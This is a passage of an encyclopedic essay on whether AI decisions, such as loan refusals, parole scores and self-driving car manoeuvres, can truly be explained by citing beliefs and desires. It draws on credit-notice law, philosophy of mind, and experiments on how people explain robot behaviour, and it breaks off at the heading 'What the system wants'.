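# Whether AI systems can explain their decisions by citing beliefs, knowledge and other mental states

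## What it means to explain a decision by citing a mental state

A mental-state explanation cites what the decision-maker believed, knew, wanted or intended. People explain their own actions this way, as in "I took an umbrella because I believed it would rain and wanted to stay dry." Banks and other organisations now leave some decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and the people affected ask for reasons, as they would ask a human official. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a mental-state explanation can be true of such a system, and about who is in a position to give one.

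Suppose a bank's AI system refuses a loan to a self-employed applicant. The bank could explain the refusal by saying that the system "took your income to be unstable and aims to avoid defaults", which cites a belief and a goal. It could instead list feature weights, which are numbers showing how much each item of the applicant's data counted towards the result (for example, 45 per cent for income variation and 20 per cent for length of residence). Or it could list every multiplication and addition the system performed between reading the form and printing "refuse".

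An applicant who is told the belief and the goal can dispute the belief by sending three years of accounts with a steady annual total. She can also accept that her income is irregular but argue that a guarantor would make default unlikely anyway. And she can predict that a salaried job would change the outcome. But all of this depends on the explanation being true. If her postcode caused the refusal, sending the accounts will not help her.

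Feature weights show a refused loan applicant which part of her form mattered, but not what the system made of it. American law requires roughly this much. *Comment for 1002.9*, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of its rule on refusal notices, requires a lender to name the factors it actually scored, but not to explain how or why a factor hurt the applicant. The notice can say "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. The CFPB also lets lenders choose which factors to name by finding those on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed. If borderline applicants average 40 points for regular income and 25 for length of residence, and this applicant got 12 and 20, the notice lists regular income first. She can then check that entry for errors and guess at what to improve. The CFPB's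 *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) gave these same two uses for the reasons, correcting a lender's mistake and improving one's credit standing. The bureau withdrew that circular on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from a statute and did not lapse with it.

A customer can do almost nothing with the arithmetic behind an automated decision, and European law reflects this. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerns an Austrian phone operator that refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer must be able to understand and challenge the decision, and that an algorithm on its own is not a sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation. The law firm Arthur Cox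 notes in *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* that a detailed description of every step is not sufficient either. The court suggested that it might help to tell people how far different data would have led to a different result. Mental-state explanations can be compared with this kind of explanation, because "with steadier deposits you would have got the contract" gives the customer something to act on without citing a belief.

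### Belief, knowledge, desire and intention

Philosophers class belief and desire as propositional attitudes, which are states directed at a proposition, roughly what a sentence expresses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the general form as "S A that P", where S is the subject, A the attitude and P the proposition. In the loan case, S is the system, A is believing and P is that the applicant's income is unstable.

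Both the attitude and the proposition matter to the explanation. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a system may believe that lenders often refuse members of some demographic group, or may have their refusal as a goal. The ethical difference is enormous, even though the proposition is the same. He adds that finding the right concepts active inside a system does not settle which proposition it represents. The concepts "income" and "unstable" could both be active whether the system represents the income as unstable or as not unstable.

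To believe something is to take it to be the case, and to desire something is to want it to be the case. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitudes* describes a common way to distinguish the two, by their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, whereas a desire is satisfied when the world comes to match it. So a false belief is a mistake, and an unfulfilled desire is not. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, believing something typically leads a person to act in ways that would satisfy their desires if the belief were true. The loan explanation therefore needs both a belief and a desire. A lender that wanted to collect late fees might hold the same belief about the applicant's income and grant the loan.

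An intention is narrower than a desire. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of how people explain things to one another, defines it as a mental state of being committed to carrying out an action or achieving an aim. If the system's goal were to avoid defaults, its intention would be to refuse this loan application. Belief also has a numerical counterpart, called credence or degree of belief, which runs from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true).

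Knowledge differs from belief in requiring truth. If the bank has mixed up two customers' accounts and the applicant's income is steady, the system may have believed that it was unstable but cannot have known it. Saying "the system knew your income was unstable" therefore assumes something the applicant may want to dispute, while "believed" leaves it open. A true belief can also fall short of knowledge. Someone who reads five o'clock off a stopped clock when it happens to be five has a true belief and even some justification for it, but most philosophers would deny that this person knows the time.

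Beliefs may also be standing or active. A person has a standing belief that Paris is the capital of France even while asleep. When the thought comes to mind and affects what the person thinks or does, it is an active judgment. Chalmers applies the distinction to the AI systems called neural networks, placing standing attitudes in the settings that stay fixed while the system runs and active ones in the temporary activity that each input causes. On this view, the bank's system might have a standing belief that irregular deposits mean an unstable income and, when it processes this applicant's form, actively judge that her income is unstable. An explanation of why the system refused her has to cite the judgment, since the system had the same standing belief when it approved the previous applicant.

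What would make any of this true of a machine depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that. Representationalists hold that a believer must have something inside that stands for the proposition and plays the right part in inference and action. Dispositionalists hold that to believe something is to be disposed to behave in certain ways in certain circumstances. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates their view with Rudolfo, an alien who becomes a tax lawyer and football fan, and whose internal makeup is unknown. It seems natural to say that Rudolfo has beliefs about tax deadlines before anyone has looked inside his head. Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the strategy of predicting a system's behavior by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, is a related approach. To decide whether the bank's system has beliefs, a representationalist will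 want to examine its internal workings, while a dispositionalist may be content to observe what it does with a few thousand applications.

Chalmers avoids part of this dispute by speaking of a system's "models", "goals" and "probabilities" instead of its beliefs and desires. These terms carry fewer assumptions and do not presuppose a mind. In this generalised sense, even a thermostat represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. But such ascriptions then seem to tell us little. If a thermostat qualifies, it is unsurprising that a loan system does too, and the interesting question is whether the explanation cites the right belief and goal.

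### Reasons and causes

A refusal can have many causes that are nobody's reason for it. A clerk may have mistyped a figure, or the developers may have trained the system on loans from a recession year. Citing these gives a causal explanation, which identifies what brought the decision about. A reason explanation is a mental-state explanation that shows what counted in favour of the decision from the decision-maker's point of view. Miller, following the psychologist Bertram Malle, observes that people already make this distinction in ordinary speech when they ask for someone's reasons for choosing a book but for the causes of a fall.

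Not every mental state that explains an action is a reason for it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) discusses Othello, who kills Desdemona because he falsely believes that she has been unfaithful. No good reason favours the killing. Othello sees her infidelity as his reason, while everybody else explains the killing by his belief in it. His jealousy also explains it, but he does not weigh his jealousy in deciding what to do. He thinks about what Desdemona has supposedly done and hardly ever about his own beliefs, which is one of the main arguments against the once dominant view that reasons are mental states. In the loan case, the system's reason, if it has one, is that the income is unstable. Someone else can say "The system believed that the income was unstable" to report that reason without claiming that it is true.

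The two kinds of explanation can coincide. In an influential 1963 paper, the philosopher Donald Davidson argued that a belief and a desire explain an action by causing it. His argument relies on cases where people have two reasons for an action but act on only one. Someone may know that vacuuming early will save time later and also annoy an inconsiderate neighbour, yet do it purely to save time. Both considerations favour the action, so only the cause can determine which was the person's reason. Similarly, the applicant's file might show an irregular income and an unpaid phone bill. Either would make the refusal look sensible, but an explanation that cites the one that did not lead to the refusal is a rationalisation.

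One way to pick out the right one is to ask what would have happened without it. Had Othello not believed Desdemona unfaithful, he would not have killed her. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* lists the belief-and-desire account's support for such claims among its attractions. The test is easy to run on software. An engineer can change the deposits in the file, leave everything else alone and see whether the refusal disappears. If it does, the deposits made a difference, but not necessarily through a belief about stability, because a system that merely added up penalty points would pass the same test.

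### Who is speaking

The sentence "the system took your income to be unstable" can come from a loan officer describing the system, from a separate tool that generates explanations, or from the system itself. Even when the wording is the same, the relevant evidence depends on the source.

Much like someone explaining a colleague's behaviour, a loan officer has to argue from a pattern of decisions. A single refusal is poor evidence that the system takes an applicant's income to be unstable, since dozens of other beliefs would fit it equally well. The evidence is stronger if the system also refuses other people with irregular deposits, lends to the same applicant once she shows a salaried contract and, if it sets overdraft limits, sets hers low.

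A separate explanation tool adds another possible source of error. Miller recommends building a second, more abstract model alongside the one that makes the decisions, solely to explain them, and he accepts that it may only approximate the original. An explanation is post hoc when the tool produces it after the decision by its own separate method. Such an explanation can be true of the explanatory model but false of the system that refused the loan. The CFPB made this point in its withdrawn circular, warning that lenders must be able to check these approximations and may be unable to do so with some models. The tool's maker therefore has to show that the tool and the system agree, on this application and on others like it. Even then, the word "took" needs separate justification, because it may come from a sentence template that a designer wrote, with a blank for the top-scoring factor.

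When a system explains its own decision by citing a mental state, the explanation is a self-report, and accuracy is not enough. A system that printed "unstable income" for every self-employed applicant it rejected would often be right, but only by luck. People give weight to each other's accounts of their reasons because they assume the speaker has some access to those reasons that an observer lacks. Giving the same weight to a system's report would require evidence that the report depends on the state it describes, so that a different judgment inside the system would have led to a different report.

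### Trained networks and language models

That evidence would be easy to gather if programmers had written the belief into the system. If the program contained a rule such as "if monthly income varies by more than 40 per cent, refuse", anyone who could read the program could see the reason for the decision. But most current AI systems are neural networks, and nobody writes their rules.

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. A unit multiplies each incoming number by the weight on its connection, adds up the results and passes on the total, usually after an adjustment such as replacing a negative total with zero. If a unit in the loan network receives 0.9 for income variation and 0.2 for length of residence, over connections with weights 1.4 and −0.5, it computes 1.26 − 0.10 and passes on 1.16. Each layer of units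 feeds the next, and the last layer gives an estimated chance of default. The bank refuses anyone whose estimate is above some threshold.

The weights start as random numbers. To train the network, developers run it on past loans whose outcomes they know. If it gives a 20 per cent chance of default for a borrower who did default, a standard calculation shows, for every weight, whether raising or lowering it slightly would have reduced the error. The training program shifts each weight a little in that direction, then repeats the process with other loans many thousands of times. Developers don't specify that irregular income matters, but if it helps to predict default in the old records, the weights will drift towards values that use it.

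After training, the bank has a complete list of the network's parameters (the weights and a few similar numbers), and an engineer can use it to repeat any calculation by hand. But the list contains nothing like "the deposits are irregular, so the income is unstable, so default is likely". The weight −0.5 has no label. It is used in the calculation for every applicant, and its effect depends on thousands of other weights. Training rewarded accurate predictions and did not require the network to reach them through steps that a person would recognise. Such steps may have formed anyway, but the list does not show whether they did. A trained model is opaque if people can inspect its calculations in full but cannot follow them as reasoning, and some models are more opaque than others.

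A large language model is a very large network of this kind that works on text. Developers first train it on huge collections of writing to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Given a passage, the network assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Developers then train it to answer questions and follow instructions, using example answers and ratings or automatic checks of its output. To write a reply, the software picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

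If a bank used a language model to decide on loans and asked it why it had refused one, the model would give a fluent answer, very likely citing a belief and a goal. But human writing is full of sentences like "I turned it down because I thought the income was unstable", and a model trained to continue human writing will produce them whether or not anything like that thought occurred when it processed the application. The fluency of an explanation is therefore very weak evidence that it is true. Assessing mental-state explanations requires evidence on three questions: whether they help the people who receive them, whether they are true of the system that made the decision, and whether the system can give them itself, in reports that depend on the states they cite.

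## Experiments on how people explain the behaviour of machines

Most research on whether mental-state explanations help the people who receive them has involved robots and self-driving cars. Many of the researchers start from Bertram Malle's psychological theory of how people explain one another's behaviour.

### Malle's theory

In Malle's theory, people explain behaviour by the agent's reasons if they take it to be intentional, and by its causes if they don't. According to Miller, intentional behaviour must come from a desire for some outcome, together with a belief that the agent can carry out the behaviour and that it will achieve that outcome. If a nurse drops a tray, her colleagues may cite the wet floor. If she leaves the ward early, they may cite a belief (she thought her shift had ended), a desire (she wanted to catch the fast train) or a valuing, Malle's term for a liking or disliking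 (she hates the night bus).

People sometimes explain an intentional action without giving the agent's reasons. They may cite the causal history of those reasons, meaning background factors that led the agent to have them. If a nurse leaves work to catch a train, "she grew up in a punctual family" could explain why she cares about catching it, although she does not think about her upbringing as she leaves. People may also cite an enabling factor, such as "a colleague covered for her", which explains how she managed to leave and not why she wanted to. If a loan system has reasons at all, its training on loans from a recession year is part of their causal history.

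Thellman and de Graaf note in *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction* that speakers also choose how to word a reason, including whether to use a mental-state marker, a word such as "thought" or "wanted". "She left because she thought her shift had ended" and "she left because her shift had ended" can report the same reason. This makes explanations of machines hard to classify. "The car stopped because a child was crossing" may report the car's belief that a child was crossing, with the marker left out, or only what triggered the brakes. Researchers will miss some mental-state explanations if they count only words like "believed", but will include too many if they count every mention of the surroundings.

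### From people to robots

In 2017 Maartje de Graaf and Malle proposed that robots and other autonomous systems should explain themselves in the way people do. As Miller summarises their argument, people assign human-like traits to artificial agents and will therefore expect explanations in the terms they use for human behaviour. A robot should cite a cause if it knocks over a glass by accident, and its beliefs and desires if it moves the glass on purpose. To do this, the robot must be able to tell its own intentional actions from accidents, as Thellman and de Graaf point out. It must also pick out the one or two reasons that matter to the listener instead of listing every goal and rejected option that its software tracked.

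In *People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences*, de Graaf and Malle (2019) examined how people explain what robots do. Datteri (2025), in a philosophical analysis of research on robots and their users, describes their method as a fine-grained qualitative analysis of people's verbal explanations. The main finding, according to Thellman and de Graaf, is that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans.

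Comparing how people explain human and robot behaviour is only fair if the behaviours are alike in other respects. People may explain a robot's action differently because they find it stranger, whatever they think about robot minds. *Are Large Language Models Aligned with People's Social Intuitions for Human-Robot Interactions?* (2024) describes relevant studies by De Graaf and Malle, in which each participant read about behaviours performed either by a human or by a robot and rated how desirable, intentional and surprising they were. The ratings for humans and robots were similar for some behaviours and different for others. Surprise also affects whether people want an explanation. Wang, Calandra and Kloes (2025), in *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, cite evidence that people expect a robot to explain itself after an error or an unexpected action, but not after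 routine success.

People apply some psychological terms to robots more readily than others. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), most of the human-like explanations people expected from robots cited perception, desire or thinking, and very few cited feeling or choice. This pattern fits the 2017 proposal, since a reason explanation roughly needs perceiving, wanting and thinking. Only two of the explanations explicitly mentioned an alternative the robot could have taken.

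### Explanations of a car's behaviour

The most detailed experiment on machines is a study of driving by Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues (2025), *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior*. They made short overhead animations of 14 traffic scenarios, with one car coloured blue. In one, the blue car slows before a right turn because a building blocks the view, then stops for pedestrians at a crossing. In another, it brakes sharply as a ball rolls into the road, and a child follows from behind a truck.

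The experiment had two stages, with different people in each. In the writing stage, 54 people each watched seven of the videos, learned where the blue car was heading and answered four questions about it in their own words:

- what the car did (a description);
- why it took these actions over others to reach its goal (a teleological explanation, meaning one that cites a purpose);
- how the scene influenced it (which the researchers call a mechanistic explanation);
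- what changes to the scene would have made it act differently (a counterfactual explanation).

The researchers called the blue car a "self-driving car" in the instructions for half of the writers and just a "car" for the other half. They removed unusable answers such as "I don't know", which left 1,347 texts.

In the rating stage, the researchers recruited 382 people and excluded 26 who failed attention checks. Each person watched one scenario and rated 13 of the explanations for it, but none of the plain descriptions. Every explanation received five to seven ratings. The raters judged how satisfying, complete and detailed each explanation was, and the researchers averaged these scores into a single measure of quality. The raters also judged how far each explanation targeted the car's goals, desires or intentions, and whether it helped them decide when to trust the car.

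Explanations written in answer to the purpose question scored slightly higher than counterfactual ones, by an estimated 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.05 to 0.13). Answers to the question about what had influenced the car had practically the same advantage, at 0.10. The evidence for a difference in trust was weak.

The content of the explanations mattered more than the question that prompted them. Raters scored an explanation higher the more it seemed to them to be about the car's goals, desires or intentions, even if its writer had been answering another question. This was the best predictor of both quality and trust among the features the researchers measured. In the crossing scene, an explanation that the car acted "to obey traffic laws and maintain the safety of the pedestrians" averaged 4.8 out of 5. "It just followed the directions" averaged 2.06, although its writer had also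 been asked for a purpose.

Gyevnar and colleagues also found purposive phrases in 138 of the 361 plain descriptions (38 per cent), and took this as a sign that people naturally treat the car as an agent. But their search counted phrases that may not express a purpose. The most common by far was "wait to", and someone who writes that a car waited for pedestrians to cross may mean little more than that it stood still until they had crossed.

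The experiment's categories do not match the distinction between explanations that cite mental states and those that do not. The researchers count "seeing the crossing" as a mechanistic cause, but in Malle's scheme it would point to a belief that served as a reason. Conversely, their teleological explanations include statements of function, such as that traffic laws exist to prevent accidents, which do not attribute a mental state to anything. The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people like to hear what a manoeuvre was for, but less evidence about whether they want to hear what the car believed or knew.

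Whether writers had read "car" or "self-driving car" made no detectable difference to how good or how purposive raters judged their explanations to be. The statistical comparison favoured "no difference" by about fifty to one on both measures. But every rater was asked about a "self-driving car", so the experiment did not test whether people accept talk of wants and intentions more readily when they think a human is driving. The researchers had also told all the writers the car's destination, and the question about purpose referred to "its goal", so even writers who might have hesitated to give a machine a goal were answering a question that assumed it had one.

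The low scores for counterfactual explanations conflict with earlier work. Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne in which an algorithm judged whether someone had drunk too much to drive. Participants were more satisfied to hear that the person would have been under the limit after three units of alcohol than to hear that five units had put the person over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that the results differ because people treat a self-driving car as an agent and a simple calculator as a device. The wording of their question may also have lowered the scores. They asked writers to change the scene until the car did something else, which can produce answers such as "if there were no pedestrians, it would have driven on" rather than counterfactuals that show why stopping was a good idea, such as "if it had not stopped, it would have hit them". Also,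 somebody watching a traffic video cannot act on a counterfactual the way a refused loan applicant can.

### When the listener does not know what a robot can see

Citing a belief explains a robot's action only if the listener can understand why the robot would hold that belief. Suppose a delivery robot stops in an empty corridor and says it believed something was in the way. The person beside it may be unable to tell whether its laser scanner detected a glass door they hadn't noticed or registered a patch of sunlight as an object. Thellman and Ziemke argue in *The Perceptual Belief Problem* that this difficulty is distinctive of social robots, because people share a space with them but often cannot tell what the robots know about it. Thellman and de Graaf add that a robot has to refer to things in terms that let the listener identify them.

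In *Do You See what I See?*, Thellman and Ziemke (2020) studied how 155 people judged what a robot believed. Participants watched a video of a humanoid robot pointing to whichever of two baskets held a ball. An experimenter then drew a curtain in front of the robot and moved the ball to the other basket. Before the robot pointed again, an eye tracker recorded which of the robot's arms participants looked at, as a sign of where they thought the robot believed the ball was. When the curtain was opaque, 11 of the 13 people who looked at either arm expected the robot to point to the old basket, as a human would. When the curtain was transparent, four of ten expected the old basket and six the new one, which is no better than guessing. Most participants looked at neither arm in time, so these figures are based on very few people.

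People predicted the robot's behaviour better as they gained experience with it. In a further experiment, the robot behaved as though it could see through the opaque curtain, or as though it could not see through the transparent one. Only 26 per cent of predictions were right on the first trial, but 64 per cent were right on the second and about 70 per cent on later ones. People who read a notice about what the robot could see or hear predicted correctly 63 per cent of the time, against 44 per cent for those who did not, but the groups were so small that the difference could be chance. The notice clearly helped in one case, when the robot could see through an opaque curtain. A sentence such as "I believed the ball was on the left" may therefore be of little use to someone who does not know how the robot came to believe it.

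People can also think a robot has beliefs that it lacks. Thellman and de Graaf report an online experiment in which 155 participants watched a human try to trick a robot by moving a ball while the robot looked away. Nineteen per cent explained the robot's next action by saying it believed the human was deceiving it. This is a second-order belief, a belief about someone else's state of mind, and Thellman and de Graaf doubt that present robots form such beliefs. To correct the mistake, a robot has to explain which beliefs it lacks as well as which it has.

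### Speaking of a mind and believing in one

One objection to these findings is that people say a machine "believes" or "wants" something without meaning what they would mean if they said it of a person. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people a film of moving geometric shapes. Viewers described the shapes as if they had beliefs and desires, though presumably none of the viewers thought that a triangle has a mental life. Gyevnar and colleagues give everyday examples, such as "my laptop won't talk to the printer", and accept that people may talk this way for convenience, without attributing any mental content to the machine.

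Later work with moving shapes shows how much such talk depends on the task. Harris (2020) found that people explaining the shapes' behaviour treated them as more human-like when they did harm than when they helped, while people predicting the behaviour showed the opposite pattern. These responses therefore do not reflect a settled opinion about whether shapes have minds.

Datteri thinks that the usual way of putting the point is confused. Researchers often write that people attribute beliefs to robots without committing themselves to the reality of those beliefs. But on his analysis, to attribute a belief to a robot just is to believe that the robot has it, so an attribution without any commitment makes little sense. What can occur without commitment is the utterance. He complains that studies infer attributions too directly from what people say or tick on a questionnaire, and he distinguishes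 several things that a person who says "the robot believes the ball is under the red cup" might think:

- A realist thinks that the robot really has the belief.
- A reductionist thinks that something non-mental makes the sentence true, for example a stored set of coordinates.
- A fictionalist thinks that it is true only within a story, as it is true that Hamlet suspects his uncle.
- An instrumentalist adopts the sentence as a tool for prediction and need not believe it.

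Given the nominal objection, people's explanations and ratings cannot show that they believe in machine minds, but they still show which explanations people produce and like. An explanation that cites mental states may also be useful to a listener who interprets it in a reductionist way. If "the system took your income to be unstable" is shorthand for a high figure in the part of the calculation that deals with deposits, sending three years of accounts may still lower that figure.

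Some of the evidence also comes from how people act. In the experiment on deception, participants who thought the robot knew about the trick were less willing to accept unfair offers from it in a later negotiation. They seem to have acted on the belief they ascribed to the robot, although suspicious people may be more likely both to see deception and to reject a bad offer.

Datteri (2026) argues that laypeople can attribute mental states to a robot while expecting it to act irrationally. If so, people may attribute beliefs without the assumption of rationality that usually makes them informative. An applicant who thinks of the bank's system this way could accept that it believed her income was unstable and still doubt that a guarantor would change its decision.

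The same uncertainty applies to people who use language models and voice assistants. In *Mentalistic stances towards AI systems*, Larghi and Datteri imagine a man who asks a smart speaker for one song, gets another, and shouts that it did not understand him. He may think that it had a false belief about what he wanted, or he may picture a series of processing steps and think that the one that turns sound into text went wrong. He would shout the same thing either way, so Larghi and Datteri suggest experiments in which the two interpretations would lead the user to behave differently.

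### Preferred explanations and true ones

None of these experiments tested whether an explanation of a machine's decision was true. Gyevnar and colleagues asked people to explain behaviour in animated scenes and did not study any particular AI model's decisions. The robot that Thellman and Ziemke filmed had no working vision, so it could not see anything, with or without the curtain. Research on what people expect does not need to test whether explanations are true, but a rater who prefers "it stopped to protect the pedestrians" cannot be judging how accurately it describes the car's computations.

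People can like an explanation without understanding it. Gyevnar and colleagues leave open whether purpose-based explanations help people predict what a self-driving car will do, and they note that satisfaction ratings can diverge from measures of how well people predict. In earlier studies with simpler settings, counterfactual explanations improved people's predictions. To test whether a belief-based explanation informs people or only pleases them, researchers would need a machine whose decision process they already knew. They could then give some people a true explanation and others a false but equally plausible one, and compare how well each group predicted the machine's next decisions.

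The difference matters most when the party giving the explanation has something to gain. Gyevnar and colleagues warn that after a crash a company could describe the car's actions in human terms to draw attention away from the people who designed it. They also suggest that an applicant refused credit may reasonably expect an explanation that cites the bank's financial goals. That explanation could be true even if the network had no goals, because the bank is the one trying to avoid losses. It would be just as true, and might be just as satisfying, if the applicant's postcode had caused the refusal.

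## The case that belief-and-desire explanations are good enough

How accurate an explanation has to be depends on what people need it for. John Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions* (2022), considers someone who wants to judge whether an automated decision was justified, perhaps to appeal against it. He argues that a short explanation in terms of beliefs and desires is often enough, even if it simplifies the network's calculations or leaves them out, as long as it reliably predicts what the system does. His argument builds on Dennett's account of how people predict complicated things.

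### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Suppose you are playing chess against a computer and want to predict its next move. Dennett describes three strategies, which he calls stances. From the physical stance, you would use the laws of physics and the exact state of the machine to follow the electrical currents from your last key press to the move on the screen. This would work in principle, but nobody could finish the calculation. From the design stance, you would ignore the circuits and rely on knowing how the program is supposed to work, assuming nothing has broken. If you knew that the program always took an undefended piece, you could predict some of its captures without any physics.

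From the intentional stance, you treat the computer as a rational player that wants to win and knows the rules and the position. In Zerilli's description, you list the 20 or 30 legal moves, rank them from best to worst and expect the computer to play one of the top four. You will sometimes be wrong, but you can rule out most moves without reading any code. You also have to assume that the program plays sensibly, not just that it works.

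Dennett calls anything that people can usefully predict in this way an intentional system. According to Stich (2011), in *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Dennett judges this by whether the predictions succeed and sets aside whether the object really has beliefs. Stich retells Dennett's comparison of a woman called Mary with two robots, Ruth and Sally. Ruth's internal processes closely model Mary's. Sally gives the same responses as Ruth to the same inputs but computes them quite differently. Mary's beliefs and desires predict the actions of all three equally well, so from the intentional stance there is no difference between them.

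That makes the intentional stance attractive for opaque models, because nobody has to find the beliefs inside them. But it has limits. The robots Ruth and Sally reach the same decision in different ways, so an explanation that fits both cannot show how either one reached it.

### Machines in human offices

Zerilli notes that organisations use AI systems for jobs that people used to do, such as assessing loan applicants or prisoners who are up for parole. When a judge passes a lenient sentence, we accept the explanation that she believed the offender was remorseful and wanted to rehabilitate him, without asking for a record of her brain activity. Zerilli argues that if such explanations are good enough for judging human decisions, we should presume that they are good enough for a machine doing the same job, though he allows that other considerations can defeat this presumption.

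Zerilli supports this position by comparing the opacity of deep networks and human brains. The neuroscientist David Marr described processes whose many parts interact so much that no description is simpler than the interaction itself. Zerilli counts both deep networks and brains among them, and his table of how well experts can follow different systems puts the two in the same row. If people are as hard to understand as networks, he sees little sense in demanding much more of the networks. In an earlier paper, *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, he and several colleagues similarly suggested that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent human decision-makers can be.

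One can accept that people are opaque and still hold machines to a higher standard. *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) grants that people often justify their actions without giving their actual reasons, and may not even know those reasons. But it argues that this does not excuse machines, and calls for explanations that are faithful to what caused the decision. Networks are also much easier to test than people. A network can be rerun on the same case with one detail changed, while a judge would remember the first version. So even if networks and brains are equally hard to interpret, a higher standard for networks need not be unfair.

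### Short explanations that predict

Apart from the comparison with people, Zerilli argues that belief-and-desire explanations are useful because they are brief and allow predictions.

To show why brevity matters, he imagines a council that bans tall buildings. It could scan its members' brains during the debate and publish the images. The scans would contain more information, but a resident who wants to contest the ban would learn far more from a sentence saying that the council wants to protect the area's recreational facilities and believes the ban is necessary to do so. She could then dispute that belief by checking whether tall buildings would harm the facilities.

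A brief explanation can be false, and to judge a decision we need to know that the factors cited really were at work. If they were, we should be able to use them to predict the same outcome in a replay of events. Zerilli therefore treats prediction as a way of verifying explanations. He does not think prediction is enough on its own, because a perfect copy of a network would predict all its decisions without helping anyone understand them.

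An explanation that meets both conditions gives the relevant facts to someone who already knows what a good decision looks like in that field, such as a chess player, or a lawyer who knows what fair sentencing requires. It does not have to show that the decision was good.

Zerilli asks that a belief-and-desire explanation predict a system's decisions "significantly better than chance", including on inputs that are new to the system, and that it be at least as accurate as the explanations human officials give. The first requirement is weak. If a tool labels half of all prisoners high-risk, an explanation that correctly predicts 60 per cent of its labels beats chance but is wrong about two prisoners in five. The second is hard to apply because, as Zerilli accepts, it may be impossible to measure how faithfully people's stated reasons reflect their motives. Tests of predictive accuracy now exist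 for language models, but Zerilli does not set a figure that explanations would have to reach.

### The beliefs of a parole tool

Zerilli's main example is a neural network that sorts prisoners into those who are likely to reoffend and those who are not. It takes in 80 facts about each prisoner, such as age, current offence and number of prior arrests. He treats these as beliefs that someone has fed into the system, like a chess program's beliefs about where the pieces are. The network also has built-in beliefs, which are the generalisations it picked up in training. They correspond to the chess program's beliefs about which moves are legal and which are best. Zerilli imagines three:

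- If the seriousness of the offence is above 8 (on a scale from 1 to 10) and the prisoner is over 21, the risk is high; otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner's record contains more than a certain number of episodes, the risk is high; otherwise it is low.
- If the prisoner has behaved well, the risk is low; otherwise it is high.

Another example is a well-behaved 18-year-old first offender whose offence is in category 7. The first rule gives low risk, because 7 is not above 8 and 18 is not over 21. A first offender is presumably under the limit for episodes, and good behaviour also gives low risk. Anyone who knows these beliefs can therefore predict the result without seeing any of the weights.

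They can criticise it too. Under the first rule, an 18-year-old with a category 10 offence also counts as low-risk, and a parole board may well ask why. Zerilli gives the example of a tool that associates criminality with being Hispanic and having a sibling who was convicted for picketing. A prisoner who learned that the tool had these beliefs could challenge the legality of her high score.

The example works because all three rules agree about the 18-year-old. For a well-behaved 30-year-old first offender with a category 9 offence, the first rule gives high risk and the other two give low risk, so the beliefs yield no prediction until someone specifies how the network balances them. Zerilli calls his rules crude, and notes that beliefs which explain one decision may not hold elsewhere and may contradict the system's other beliefs. But parole boards mostly need help with prisoners whose records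 give mixed evidence about risk, and for these a short list of beliefs may leave out what decided the case.

An explanation can predict a network's decisions accurately and still give the wrong reason for them. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, supposes that age and ethnicity are correlated in prison records, and that an explanation tool cites a prisoner's age when the network relied on ethnicity. Suppose age and ethnicity lead to the same label for 90 prisoners out of 100. The explanation would then predict about 90 of the network's labels correctly, and the ten or so it got wrong would be the cases that could expose the discrimination.

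Zerilli discusses a similar case in reverse, in which an explanation cites race although the model used only age and criminal history. He finds the explanation somewhat misleading but still valuable if it predicts the scores. His best answer to Peters's case would be that an explanation must also predict results for unusual inputs. The explanation that cited age would then fail if changing only the ethnicity in a prisoner's file changed the label. This answer is reasonable, but it requires much more than predicting better than chance. To pass every such test, an explanation has to identify what makes a difference inside the model, which brings back much of the realism that Zerilli said a good explanation could do without.

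### When belief adds something to a rule

The parole rules are just as brief and predictive without the word "belief". Zerilli accepts the general point that an explanation which mentions no mental states will do equally well if it is short and accurate. This raises the question of why anyone should talk about what the tool believes.

In *Folk-Psychological Explanations*, Bennett holds that talk of beliefs and desires is legitimate when it brings out a pattern that no single mechanical rule captures, and more legitimate the more mechanisms the pattern spans. A single rule covers everything a thermostat does: its switch closes at 66 degrees and opens at 70. Bennett thinks we should therefore explain the thermostat by that rule, and that it is false to say it wants the room at 68. An animal looking for food runs, digs, climbs or keeps still in response to many different sights, sounds and smells.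 No one mechanism unites these movements, but in each case the animal does what it thinks will get it food.

Zerilli's imaginary tool does badly on this test because it only applies a few rules to fixed entries on a form to choose one of two labels. A real network with 80 inputs may do better if no simple rule fits its behaviour, but then the short explanation will also fit less well. A language model that reads case files in ordinary prose is a stronger candidate. It may draw the same conclusion from "he missed both appointments" and "nobody saw him on the 4th or the 11th", which share almost no words and are similar mainly in what they are evidence for.

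Zerilli could reply that his argument only needs belief talk to be useful, and that it is useful whenever nobody knows the mechanism. Bennett accepts ignorance of the mechanism as a fallback justification for explanations that cite belief and desire, but he would be disappointed if there were no better one. He thinks it matters whether a single mechanism exists, not whether anyone has found it.

### What the system wants

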